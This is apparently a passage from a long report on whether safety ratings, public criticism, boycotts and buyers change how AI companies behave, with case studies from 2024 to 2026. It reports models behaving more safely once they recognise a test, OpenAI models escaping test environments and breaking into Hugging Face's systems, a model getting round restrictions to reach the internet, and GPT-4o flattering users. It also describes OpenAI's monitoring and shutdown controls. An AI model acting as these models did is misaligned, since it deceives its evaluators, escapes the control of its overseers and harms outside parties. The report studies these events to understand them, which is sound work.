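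Buyers also learn little from the ranking about models that act on their own, for example by operating a company's software. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on a rating that covers such behavior and shows large differences between leading models. The worst results were among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### When a good score misleads

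A safety test may mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave dozens of models ordinary capability tests, combined each model's results into a single capability score, and checked how closely results on safety tests followed that score. Many followed it closely, including results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore release a more capable model and cite its higher safety scores as progress on safety without doing any extra safety work. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing.

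A capable model that makes fewer mistakes is safer for a customer who relies on its answers, but a safety score that reflects only this adds nothing to the capability score the customer has already seen. Microsoft's catalogue uses TruthfulQA to compare how truthful models are. It also uses a test of knowledge about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, in which a high score counts against the model. This test favours less capable models, which can look safe because they can't answer the questions.

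Later results suggest that whether safety scores simply follow capability depends on the test. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, a summary of a project that tracks model risks, reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored far higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety. The project's safety tests evidently did not just follow capability. That makes them more useful to buyers, who can't assume that a newer, more capable model is safer.

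Developers can also choose which results to publish. Suppose a developer can run a safety test in ten equally reasonable ways, and the results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. If it publishes only the best of the ten, its score will be about 4.6 points too high on average, enough to beat an equally safe rival that published its first result. An outside body that tests every model in the same way, as Microsoft does, removes this advantage, but it cannot stop developers from training their models to do well on a public test. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that companies present their products as safer than the alternatives when, for the largest risks, the differences are marginal.

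Even an honest test can fail if the model recognises it. Test questions often look artificial, and a model that notices this may behave more carefully than it would with a real customer. OpenAI has said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a report by The Decoder listed on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page. This can reverse a ranking. If a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, testers would see it misbehave 1% of the time. A second model that misbehaves in 2% of tasks and never recognises a test would look twice as bad, so a buyer who trusted the scores would pick the first model even though the second is much safer.

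### Have ratings changed anything?

No study has shown that any of these ratings changed which AI model customers bought. Anthropic has held the institute's top grade while its sales grew rapidly, but customers had other reasons to choose it, such as its models' skill at coding.

The evidence that ratings change developers' conduct is thin too. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators, neither of which involves customers. Seven companies put effort into being graded by writing reports for Stanford's index, but average transparency still fell. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it, not on incentives across the industry.

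Meta received a higher grade from the Future of Life Institute in July 2026, and the institute's reviewers credited it with a more detailed framework. The grading may have prompted that improvement, but several companies updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so Meta might have done the same without being graded. Meanwhile, the four highest-ranked companies weakened their promises to pause, and xAI, which had answered the institute's survey for earlier editions, did not answer it for this one.

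### The case for standard disclosures

Ratings would be more useful if developers had to report the same facts in the same form, as companies do in their financial accounts. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) propose standard disclosures on subjects including data collection and privacy, the use of energy and computing power, a model's intended behaviour, and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They expect insurers to use the information to set prices, auditors to check claims, procurement departments to choose suppliers, and investors to decide where to put their money.

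They argue that uncertainty about risk puts companies off AI, and express this with a formula from finance:

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λσ(X).

Suppose a company values an AI investment at E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the return it expects, σ(X) is the standard deviation of that return, and λ measures how much the company dislikes uncertainty. If a bank expects an AI system to earn it $10 million, with a standard deviation of $4 million, and λ is 1, the system is worth $6 million to the bank. If good disclosures convinced the bank that the standard deviation was only $2 million, the value would rise to $8 million. The developer would then profit from its openness by charging more or winning a sale it would otherwise have lost.

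Tomei and colleagues note that E(X) in the same formula counts only the buyer's own returns unless someone adds the harm to others. If disclosures revealed that a model was easy to misuse against strangers, the bank's calculation might therefore not change at all. The researchers accept that market forces alone cannot adequately protect society.

Developers may object that detailed disclosures would give away trade secrets, and describing a model's weaknesses could help attackers as well as customers. Tomei and colleagues suggest audits as a compromise, since an auditor can examine confidential material and publish only a conclusion. But the auditor has to be independent, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety tests. A standard form would also burden small developers, and it could become a box-ticking exercise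 if nobody verifies the answers. Voluntary disclosure looks unpromising after the fall in Stanford's scores, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) calls for more aggressive government intervention where important information is still missing.

Insurers might make better use of information about a developer's safety practices than customers do. Tomei and colleagues describe how owners of commercial buildings responded to rising premiums by making improvements such as new roofs, because safer buildings were cheaper to insure. An insurer that covers a developer's liability would have to pay if a court awarded damages to a stranger injured by the developer's model. The insurer would therefore have a financial reason to read about risks that a customer could ignore, at least where the law makes someone pay for the harm.

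## What has public criticism made AI companies change?

Several times since 2024, an AI company has changed something within days or weeks of criticism from journalists, researchers, politicians, users or its own staff. It is hard to show that the criticism caused the change, because regulators, courts or employees were often pressing the company at the same time, and sometimes the company already had its own reasons to act.

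### Four disputes from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Within about a week, chief executive Sam Altman had apologised and OpenAI had released most former employees from the promise. Customers had little to do with the reversal. The terms affected AI researchers, who can easily find work elsewhere, and a company known for threatening former staff would struggle to recruit more of them.

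The concession was also narrow. In June, 13 people signed a public letter on behalf of current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff, asking for protection from retaliation. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Some safety staff have since gained legal protection, but through a state law, California's SB 53.

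OpenAI moved even faster in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, excessively flattering. Users posted examples of it praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within four days. The company later said that users in small trials had liked the update, and that it went ahead with the release even though some expert testers felt something was slightly off. The flattery harmed ChatGPT's own users, who could see it happening, and OpenAI gave up very little by going back to the previous version.

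Users don't always ask for the safer product. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was colder, and within days paying subscribers could use GPT-4o again. OpenAI kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, which critics considered a breach of a pledge it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google called the release experimental and said it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a short card in April, about three weeks after the release, while general availability came only in June. The criticism therefore probably led Google to publish the card about two months earlier than planned, although critics complained that this first card contained little about dangerous capabilities. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November together with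 its model card.

A similar delay today would also raise a legal question, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety report when they release a new frontier model. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. Documents that the law now requires can't be attributed to public criticism.

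Elon Musk's company xAI resisted for longer. Around the end of 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. India's IT ministry sent X a formal notice on 2 January 2026, the British regulator Ofcom contacted the company urgently a few days later, and on 8 January the European Commission ordered it to keep relevant documents. On 9 January, after more than a week of public outrage, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this merely made creating unlawful images a premium service. Over the next few days, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain and California opened investigations. On 14 January, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.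 Governments were pressing the company before it took either step, so public anger alone can't explain the paywall or the ban. The ban also didn't fully work, since Reuters reporters still obtained sexualised images in early February.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal testing environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models had carried it out.

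*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes the company's response. Straight after the incident, OpenAI halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. The largest run it had planned stayed on hold after that.

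The third part was a set of permanent controls. OpenAI began to require stronger barriers between its test environments and the internet. It also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. Under the new system, automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

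OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run models during training and testing. The addition to the company's total computing is smaller. It would be 5%, for example, if the monitored work made up a quarter of the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for it. In September the company's research chief, Mark Chen, said it had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing from training toward safety, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* interview. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that experts put the computing cost of investigating the hack at $4 million to $15 million. That was a one-time expense, while the expense of monitoring grows as OpenAI trains more.

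The controls soon proved inadequate. On 20 September another model under test got around its restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. This was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since announcing the August measures (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). But the company's monitors caught it, and OpenAI disclosed it within a week. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, although it could have fixed the fault and carried on. By the time it resumed, it had barred live internet access from frontier training (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

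By November OpenAI had tightened the rules further. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools, pauses work automatically if a research model reaches the internet, and can cut off such a model within 35 seconds of a stop order. OpenAI also said it had held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because they needed more time to meet its safety standards. The measures have lasted four months and grown stricter, which is more than most of the earlier disputes achieved. But four months is a short time, and politicians and prosecutors were watching the company throughout.

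### Did criticism cause OpenAI's response?

Altman said in July that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Forlini reports, though it added that the incident had underlined the urgency. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) instead describes the company as denying that the measures were *simply* a reaction. OpenAI presented them as part of a general tightening of standards as its models became more capable.

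The two statements can be reconciled, since one was about a pause and the other about permanent safeguards. But neither is good evidence of OpenAI's motive, because the company had a reason to prefer each explanation at the time. In July, Altman was talking to reporters on Capitol Hill, where it helped to show that the company had taken the incident seriously. By August, OpenAI was announcing a long-term policy, and a company looks more competent if it planned to raise its standards than if it raised them because it got caught.

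OpenAI also gave a forthcoming model, Astra, as a reason for tightening its controls. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might have reached "Critical" cyber capability, the most severe level in its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework requires safeguards for such a model during development, even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI might therefore have had to tighten its controls even if Hugging Face had never been attacked.

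The incident probably explains the training pause better than the finding on Astra does. OpenAI stopped the riskiest research runs immediately after the incident, and Kahn reports that the training pause began in late July. Both came before the finding, although researchers may have suspected the result earlier. The finding probably explains at least some of the permanent monitoring, because the requirement to monitor all use of Astra with tools came with it.

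The new controls may also have been a response to the incident itself rather than to criticism of it. OpenAI's managers had just learned that their test environment could not contain their models, a problem any sensible company would want to fix even if the incident stayed secret. If, for example, the chance of new controls was 80% after a secret incident and 95% after a public one, publicity would have raised the chance by only 15 percentage points, but observers would be tempted to attribute the controls entirely to publicity. OpenAI may also have acted to head off criticism it expected, which would count as a reputational effect even though it came before most of the complaints.

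Governments had also been pressing OpenAI. US officials had already made it delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 because of the model's capabilities (Fortune, 2026), so the company had reason to fear that they would delay its next model too. On 3 August the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Committee on Homeland Security Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, had also signed a petition asking the US government to support international tools for slowing AI development.

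Anthropic offers a rough comparison with OpenAI. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during testing but said it did not need to slow down. Evidently, such an incident does not always lead to a pause. But the two companies differed in the scale of their incidents, their safety rules and the amount of criticism they received, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered. OpenAI's published explanation does not mention losing customers or the fear of losing them, although a company would be unlikely to announce either.

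### What OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld

Critics also wanted OpenAI to explain what had happened. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, within days of the company's admission, former board member Helen Toner called for far more detail and co-founder John Schulman, who now works at another AI company, asked for a detailed transcript. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, then published it on 26 August, 36 days after confirming its role. According to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026), the report showed that the company had missed earlier warnings and that its own training may have encouraged some of the behaviour.

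OpenAI was much less willing to release the logs that members of Congress had asked for, which recorded what its models did. On 10 August Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led 28 members in a letter complaining that the company had not released the relevant logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026). Three weeks later, OpenAI replied by pointing to its own publications and to outside reviews, including work by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. The company had still not released the logs, and the outside investigators had received six days of supervised access to records covering less than three weeks. It also had not published the instructions it gave the models or said how many times its models had reached the internet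 without permission.

A week later Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) complained of reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures, and that changes to GPT-6 Astra, by then its newest model, had made the model harder to audit. The following day Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a Republican-led Senate subcommittee was also investigating the company.

Legal demands may not have worked much better. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's allegation that the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI could have good reasons to withhold logs, which might reveal trade secrets or help attackers, but the logs would also be valuable evidence against it. In the *Complaint for Abatement,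 Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General argues that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the preceding weeks. Detailed records could help prove or refute that claim.

Critics of the limited outside review got something closer to what they wanted. On the day California sued, OpenAI announced that METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The state's earlier subpoenas and the letters from Congress may have prompted the arrangement, but the lawsuit did not, since OpenAI could hardly have organised it in a day. The arrangement is a pilot, and OpenAI could end or narrow it once attention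 fades.

### Which changes critics win most easily

The disputes are easier to compare side by side, with the Hugging Face affair divided by what critics wanted:

| Complaint | What changed | How soon | Did it last? | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's terms for departing staff (2024) | Released most former staff | About a week | Yes | Staff and recruitment |
| Flattering GPT-4o update (2025) | Withdrew the update | Four days | Yes, but the original GPT-4o returned after user protests | Little |
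| Missing Gemini 2.5 Pro card (2025) | Published a short card | Three weeks | Yes, for Gemini 3 Pro | An international pledge |
| Sexualised Grok images (2026) | Paywall, then a ban | Two to three weeks | Only partly effective | Regulators, two national blocks |
| Weak controls at OpenAI (2026) | Pauses and permanent monitoring | Days to four weeks | Yes, and became stricter | Officials, Congress, staff, its own rules |
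| Too little detail on the incident (2026) | Technical report | Five weeks | A single report | Congress |
| Limited outside review (2026) | On-site assessors | About 11 weeks | Too early to tell | Congress, state investigation |
| Unreleased logs (2026) | Nothing by the September deadline | – | – | Congress |

Critics are most successful when they ask for a document that the company can write itself. Google needed only to describe a model it had already built, and OpenAI could choose which parts of its investigation to publish. Releasing the logs would have taken no more staff time than writing a technical report, and perhaps less, but it would have let outsiders check the company's account. Companies seem to resist such releases because they would lose control over how events are presented.

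Withdrawing a feature can be even quicker if a replacement exists and the feature annoys its users, as was the case with the GPT-4o update. Grok's image editing harmed the people in the pictures, but the users making the pictures wanted the feature, so xAI had less commercial reason to remove it.

Only OpenAI accepted a substantial lasting burden, and it did so after an extraordinary incident, under combined pressure from its own rules, its staff and several branches of government. It also had a selfish reason to act, since a model that can escape a test environment endangers OpenAI's own systems. The delay to its products was apparently modest, as OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by 9 September, about a month after deciding that the model might be critically dangerous. The episode is poor evidence that critics could win an equally burdensome change over a less dramatic problem, such as a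 developer cutting its safety testing from six weeks to one.

These cases probably make criticism look more powerful than it is, because people tend to remember the disputes in which something changed. For example, expert reviewers marked the leading developers down in the 2026 *AI Safety Index* for weakening their promises to pause development, but no developer is known to have restored a promise in response.

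According to EconoTimes, California is asking a court to order safeguards at OpenAI because of at least 80 incidents in which the company's models escaped their test environments. If the state wins, OpenAI could lose the freedom to relax some of the controls it now describes as voluntary.

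## Do consumers leave over a company's safety or ethical choices?

QuitGPT, a campaign to persuade people to stop using ChatGPT, began in January 2026, weeks before the military contract that made it famous. Its early complaints were mostly political. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* reports that supporters objected to US immigration enforcement using ChatGPT-style models. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that they also objected to a $25 million donation from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political fund supporting Donald Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* adds two complaints about the product, the new advertisements and the removal of GPT-4o.

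On 27 February the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified network. Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* reports that QuitGPT accused OpenAI of endangering everyone for profit, called a protest outside its San Francisco headquarters for 3 March, and recommended switching to Claude, Google's Gemini or one of several smaller services. Google had a lower grade than OpenAI in the latest *AI Safety Index*, so people who followed this advice did not necessarily switch to a developer with better safety practices.

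### What the boycott figures measure

Most news reports relied on Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use. In the firm's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, Lee (2026) reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday 28 February, to nearly four times Friday's number. This doesn't measure the share of users who left. If one user in 2,000 deleted the app on Friday, for example, about one in 500 did so on Saturday. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a paid subscription or prevent someone from using ChatGPT in a browser.

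The number of people using the app changed much less. US daily users fell 13% on the Saturday, but Lee also puts the total only 2% below the previous week's, so some of the fall was probably an ordinary weekend dip. ChatGPT's US downloads also fell 13% that day, but they had risen 14% on the Friday, so they returned to about Thursday's level.

Claude's US downloads rose 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, slightly more than doubling in two days. Appfigures, a competing firm, put the Saturday rise at 88%, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026). Appfigures also estimated that Claude overtook ChatGPT in daily US downloads that day, while Sensor Tower first dated this to 2 March and later to 1 March. Both firms estimate downloads rather than count them, so small differences between their figures mean little.

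ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times the size of Claude's. If 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by about 60%, while OpenAI might have struggled to distinguish the loss from normal variation. The protest was much easier to see in ChatGPT's reviews in Apple's US store, where one-star ratings rose 775% on the Saturday and more than 5,000 arrived on 2 March.

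About a week after the deal, QuitGPT claimed more than 2.5 million participants. FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) says this counted people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott on social media. In February, QuitGPT's website defined its count as people who had shared the boycott or signed up, either of which a person could do without giving up ChatGPT. OpenAI was then reporting more than 900 million weekly users, so even if every participant had quit ChatGPT, they would have made up only about 0.3% of its users.

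Alberto (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, worked out what a much larger boycott would cost OpenAI. If 10 million people left and 5% of them had been paying, the company would lose 500,000 subscriptions, worth around $10 million a month. Over a year, that is about 0.4% of the roughly $30 billion in revenue it was aiming for in 2026.

The formula from the earlier worked example, in which a piece of safety work cost $10 per customer a year, shows how weak such an incentive is. If buyers were certain to find out within a year that the developer had skipped the work, but only 0.3% of them left, the expected loss at the same 10% interest rate would be 0.003/1.1, or about 0.27% of the value of the business. The work would pay for itself only if the developer's margin were at least $10/0.0027, or about $3,700 per customer a year, while ChatGPT's standard paid plan costs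 about $240 a year. However, the formula leaves out the effects of bad publicity and staff anger, and OpenAI faced a lot of both.

### Did the shift last?

ChatGPT uninstalls stayed high for longer than a weekend. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that they peaked in the week of 9–15 March, at about three times the app's average, and that many people who deleted ChatGPT appeared to switch to Claude. But Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from 1 to 5 March. ChatGPT led on every later day up to the June report, although by a much smaller margin than before the boycott.

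Sensor Tower, OpenAI, the web-traffic firm Similarweb and the card-spending analyst Indagari provide the longer-term figures:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users | Over 900 million (February 2026) | About 1.2 billion (November 2026) |
| ChatGPT's share of AI assistant users | Above 50% (January 2026) | 46.4% (May 2026) |
| Claude's share of the US market | 4.4% (May 2025) | Nearly 14% (May 2026) |
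| Claude's share of worldwide chatbot web visits | Under 2% (October 2025) | 11.7% (October 2026) |
| Claude's paying US consumers (January 2026 = 100) | 100 | About 175 (mid-May 2026) |

ChatGPT thus lost market share while still gaining users. International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) estimates that ChatGPT has gained roughly 300 million weekly users since February. At that rate, OpenAI would replace 2.5 million people in under three days. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports a record 61 billion ChatGPT sessions in September, more than four-fifths of the total for six leading chatbots. That share is much higher than Sensor Tower's 46.4% partly because Graphite counted visits, so people who use a chatbot many times a day count more.

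Claude's total audience is harder to measure. In March, TechCrunch's *Anthropic's Claude popularity with paying consumers is skyrocketing* (2026) found estimates ranging from 18 million to 30 million consumers. *ChatGPT's market share slips below 50% for first time* (Mehta, 2026) gives Sensor Tower's figure for May as 245 million monthly users across web and apps. Claude can't have grown that much in two months, so the figures must measure different things.

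Claude was already gaining subscribers before OpenAI signed its deal. TechCrunch commissioned an analysis of card payments by about 28 million US consumers, which showed that new Claude subscriptions rose most sharply between late January, when the press began covering Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and 26 February. Some of those customers may have subscribed because they supported Anthropic's stand, but they could not have been reacting to OpenAI's deal, which came later. In the same weeks, Anthropic also released new tools for office work and ran Super Bowl commercials mocking the advertisements in ChatGPT. Claude rose from 42nd place in Apple's App Store into the top ten after the commercials, according to Fortune (2026).

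Gemini also gained users, although Google had no part in the dispute. Alberto reports that ChatGPT's share of the US mobile market had already fallen from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, before most people had heard of QuitGPT.

The boycott probably helped Claude more than it hurt ChatGPT. It introduced Claude to many people who had never tried it, and some of them kept using it for other reasons. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that Claude's paying audience kept growing after the March spike. The share of users who stopped using Claude had also fallen by 20 percentage points to 36%, according to data from the analytics firm Apptopia in EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*, though ChatGPT's was lower, at 25%. The card data showed that OpenAI was also adding paid subscribers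 rapidly in March.

### Why OpenAI amended its contract

On 2 March, three days after announcing its Pentagon contract, OpenAI changed the surveillance terms. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives both versions. The original let the military use the models for "all lawful purposes" and ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The revision added a ban on intentionally using OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. Axios points out that the earlier wording would have let the military use location records, browsing histories and financial information bought from data brokers. The Pentagon also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

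The new terms still forbid only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, and lawyers doubted how enforceable they were. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, called the surveillance wording a significant improvement but said it did not address autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). OpenAI maintained that the original contract already prevented the models' use in autonomous weapons, because the military could access them only through the cloud and could not install them on a weapon.

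Customers and staff were both angry during those three days. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* credits the two groups together for the amendment. Many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and Nolan reports that a research scientist posted publicly that the deal wasn't worth it. Altman explained the amendment in a memo to employees before sharing it on X, and admitted that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He had also tried to answer thousands of questions from the public. Neither Axios nor Nolan says lawmakers played any part in the change.

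Staff pressure probably mattered at least as much as customer pressure. OpenAI had lost very little revenue by 2 March, but losing a few dozen researchers could have set back its work. The two pressures also reinforced each other, since it is harder to defend an employer when friends are deleting its product. Altman himself approached the Pentagon to reopen the contract, so the change came from OpenAI.

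Neither party gave up much in the amendment. A Pentagon official told Axios that the dispute had never been about mass surveillance. If so, the department gave up nothing it wanted. The new clause protects Americans, including many ChatGPT users, while the victims of an autonomous weapon would mostly be foreigners who have never bought anything from OpenAI. This fits the theory that customers win more protection for themselves than for third parties, although the Pentagon may have been less willing to negotiate over weapons.

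The boycott of OpenAI continued after the amendment, and uninstalls peaked the following week. QuitGPT was still active in June, when it turned its attention to OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

QuitGPT's complaint about Brockman's political donations may have had a delayed effect. Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, which campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Brockman decided not to fulfil the promise after an intense backlash. But QuitGPT's supporters had cited a different donation in February, and by autumn the Brockmans had many other critics.

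### When users want less caution

Consumers had gotten more of what they wanted, and sooner, in August 2025, when their complaints about GPT-5 led OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. Many of them had used the older model for companionship, creative writing or emotional support. On 8 August, the day after GPT-5's launch, Altman promised to restore it for paying subscribers.

GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o in at least one respect. In OpenAI's tests with questions designed to provoke flattery, GPT-4o gave flattering answers 14.5% of the time and GPT-5 less than 6%. In principle, customer pressure should work well against flattery, because a model that praises a user's worst ideas mainly harms that user. But many users experienced the flattery as warmth rather than harm and asked for more of it.

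In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI. The next month OpenAI began moving sensitive or emotional conversations to a more cautious model, even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. Subscribers complained that OpenAI was treating paying adults like children and not giving them the product they had chosen. OpenAI kept the routing, but in October Altman acknowledged that restrictions meant to protect people with mental health problems had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many others, and said the company would relax them.

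OpenAI said that by January 2026 only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o on any given day, and it retired the model in February despite another round of protests. That 0.1% may have been several hundred thousand people, not far below the number of supporters QuitGPT claimed. Some people probably belonged to both groups, since anger over GPT-4o helped the boycott grow, so a developer would be wrong to read every cancellation in February as a demand for more caution.

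The GPT-4o protesters had practical advantages over QuitGPT. They wanted one specific thing, many of them were already paying for it, and OpenAI could supply it by restoring an existing model. Complaints about refusals have a similar advantage, because users notice at once when a model declines their request but never learn when its refusal to help someone else has protected them from fraud.

### What people say they would pay for

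Direct evidence on what consumers would pay for a safer chatbot is scarce, and the boycott adds little because people could switch without paying more. Claude's basic subscription costs $20 a month, the same as ChatGPT's, and both have free versions. People who switched lost some time and perhaps their chat history, though Anthropic had recently added a way to import a user's saved information from other chatbots.

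Polls show strong public support for caution in general. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, surveyed more than 3,000 American adults. About 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. But the question was about government rules that would bind every company, so the answers don't show whether people would give anything up to choose a safer one.

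Use of chatbots has risen along with concern about them. TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026) cites a June survey in which 49% of US adults used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, while other polls found more Americans worried than excited about AI. The article quotes the head of a company that sells personal data for AI training, who suggests that critics who use chatbots do not mean what they say. But these critics may be sincere and see no point in quitting alone, and they can consistently use the product while voting for stricter rules.

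Research on other products gives a better idea of how far consumers will act on ethical preferences when doing so costs money. *Consumer Demand for the Fair Trade Label* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) reports an experiment in 26 stores of a US grocery chain. Sales of two popular coffees rose by almost 10% when they carried a Fair Trade label instead of a meaningless one. Buyers of the more expensive coffee mostly kept buying it when its price rose by 8%, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30% when its price rose by 9%. Some shoppers will evidently pay more to help strangers, but many will help only if it costs them nothing. The shoppers also had a simple label to go by, and AI models have no equivalent that most consumers would recognise.

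Social media can be a poor guide even to whether sales will rise or fall. In 2020 the head of Goya, an American food company, praised Donald Trump, and calls for a boycott outnumbered messages of support online. But Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu (2023), in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, found that Goya's sales rose by 22%, as supporters bought more, and that the increase disappeared within three weeks. Claude's gains have lasted much longer, but that may be partly because many of its new users were trying it for the first time, whereas people who bought Goya's beans to make a point were already familiar with beans.

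## Do businesses change AI supplier after a safety failure?

Businesses can leave an AI developer more easily than they can leave most software suppliers, partly because many already pay a second one. Ramp, which issues payment cards to businesses and handles their bills, can see which developers its customers pay. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52% of the firms that pay OpenAI or Anthropic pay both. These firms can shift work from one to the other without finding a new supplier. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that about 4% of each developer's business customers were leaving every month at the start of 2026. At that rate, nearly four in ten would leave within a year, though some might come back.

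### What makes switching easy or hard

Switching is easiest in programming, which is also where businesses spend most of their AI money. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both let a model write and edit software. *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, by Ramp's lead economist Ara Kharazian, calls the cost of moving between the two companies' models minimal. VentureBeat (2026) reports that Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, largely on Claude Code and another coding tool, and was soon testing Codex as a hedge.

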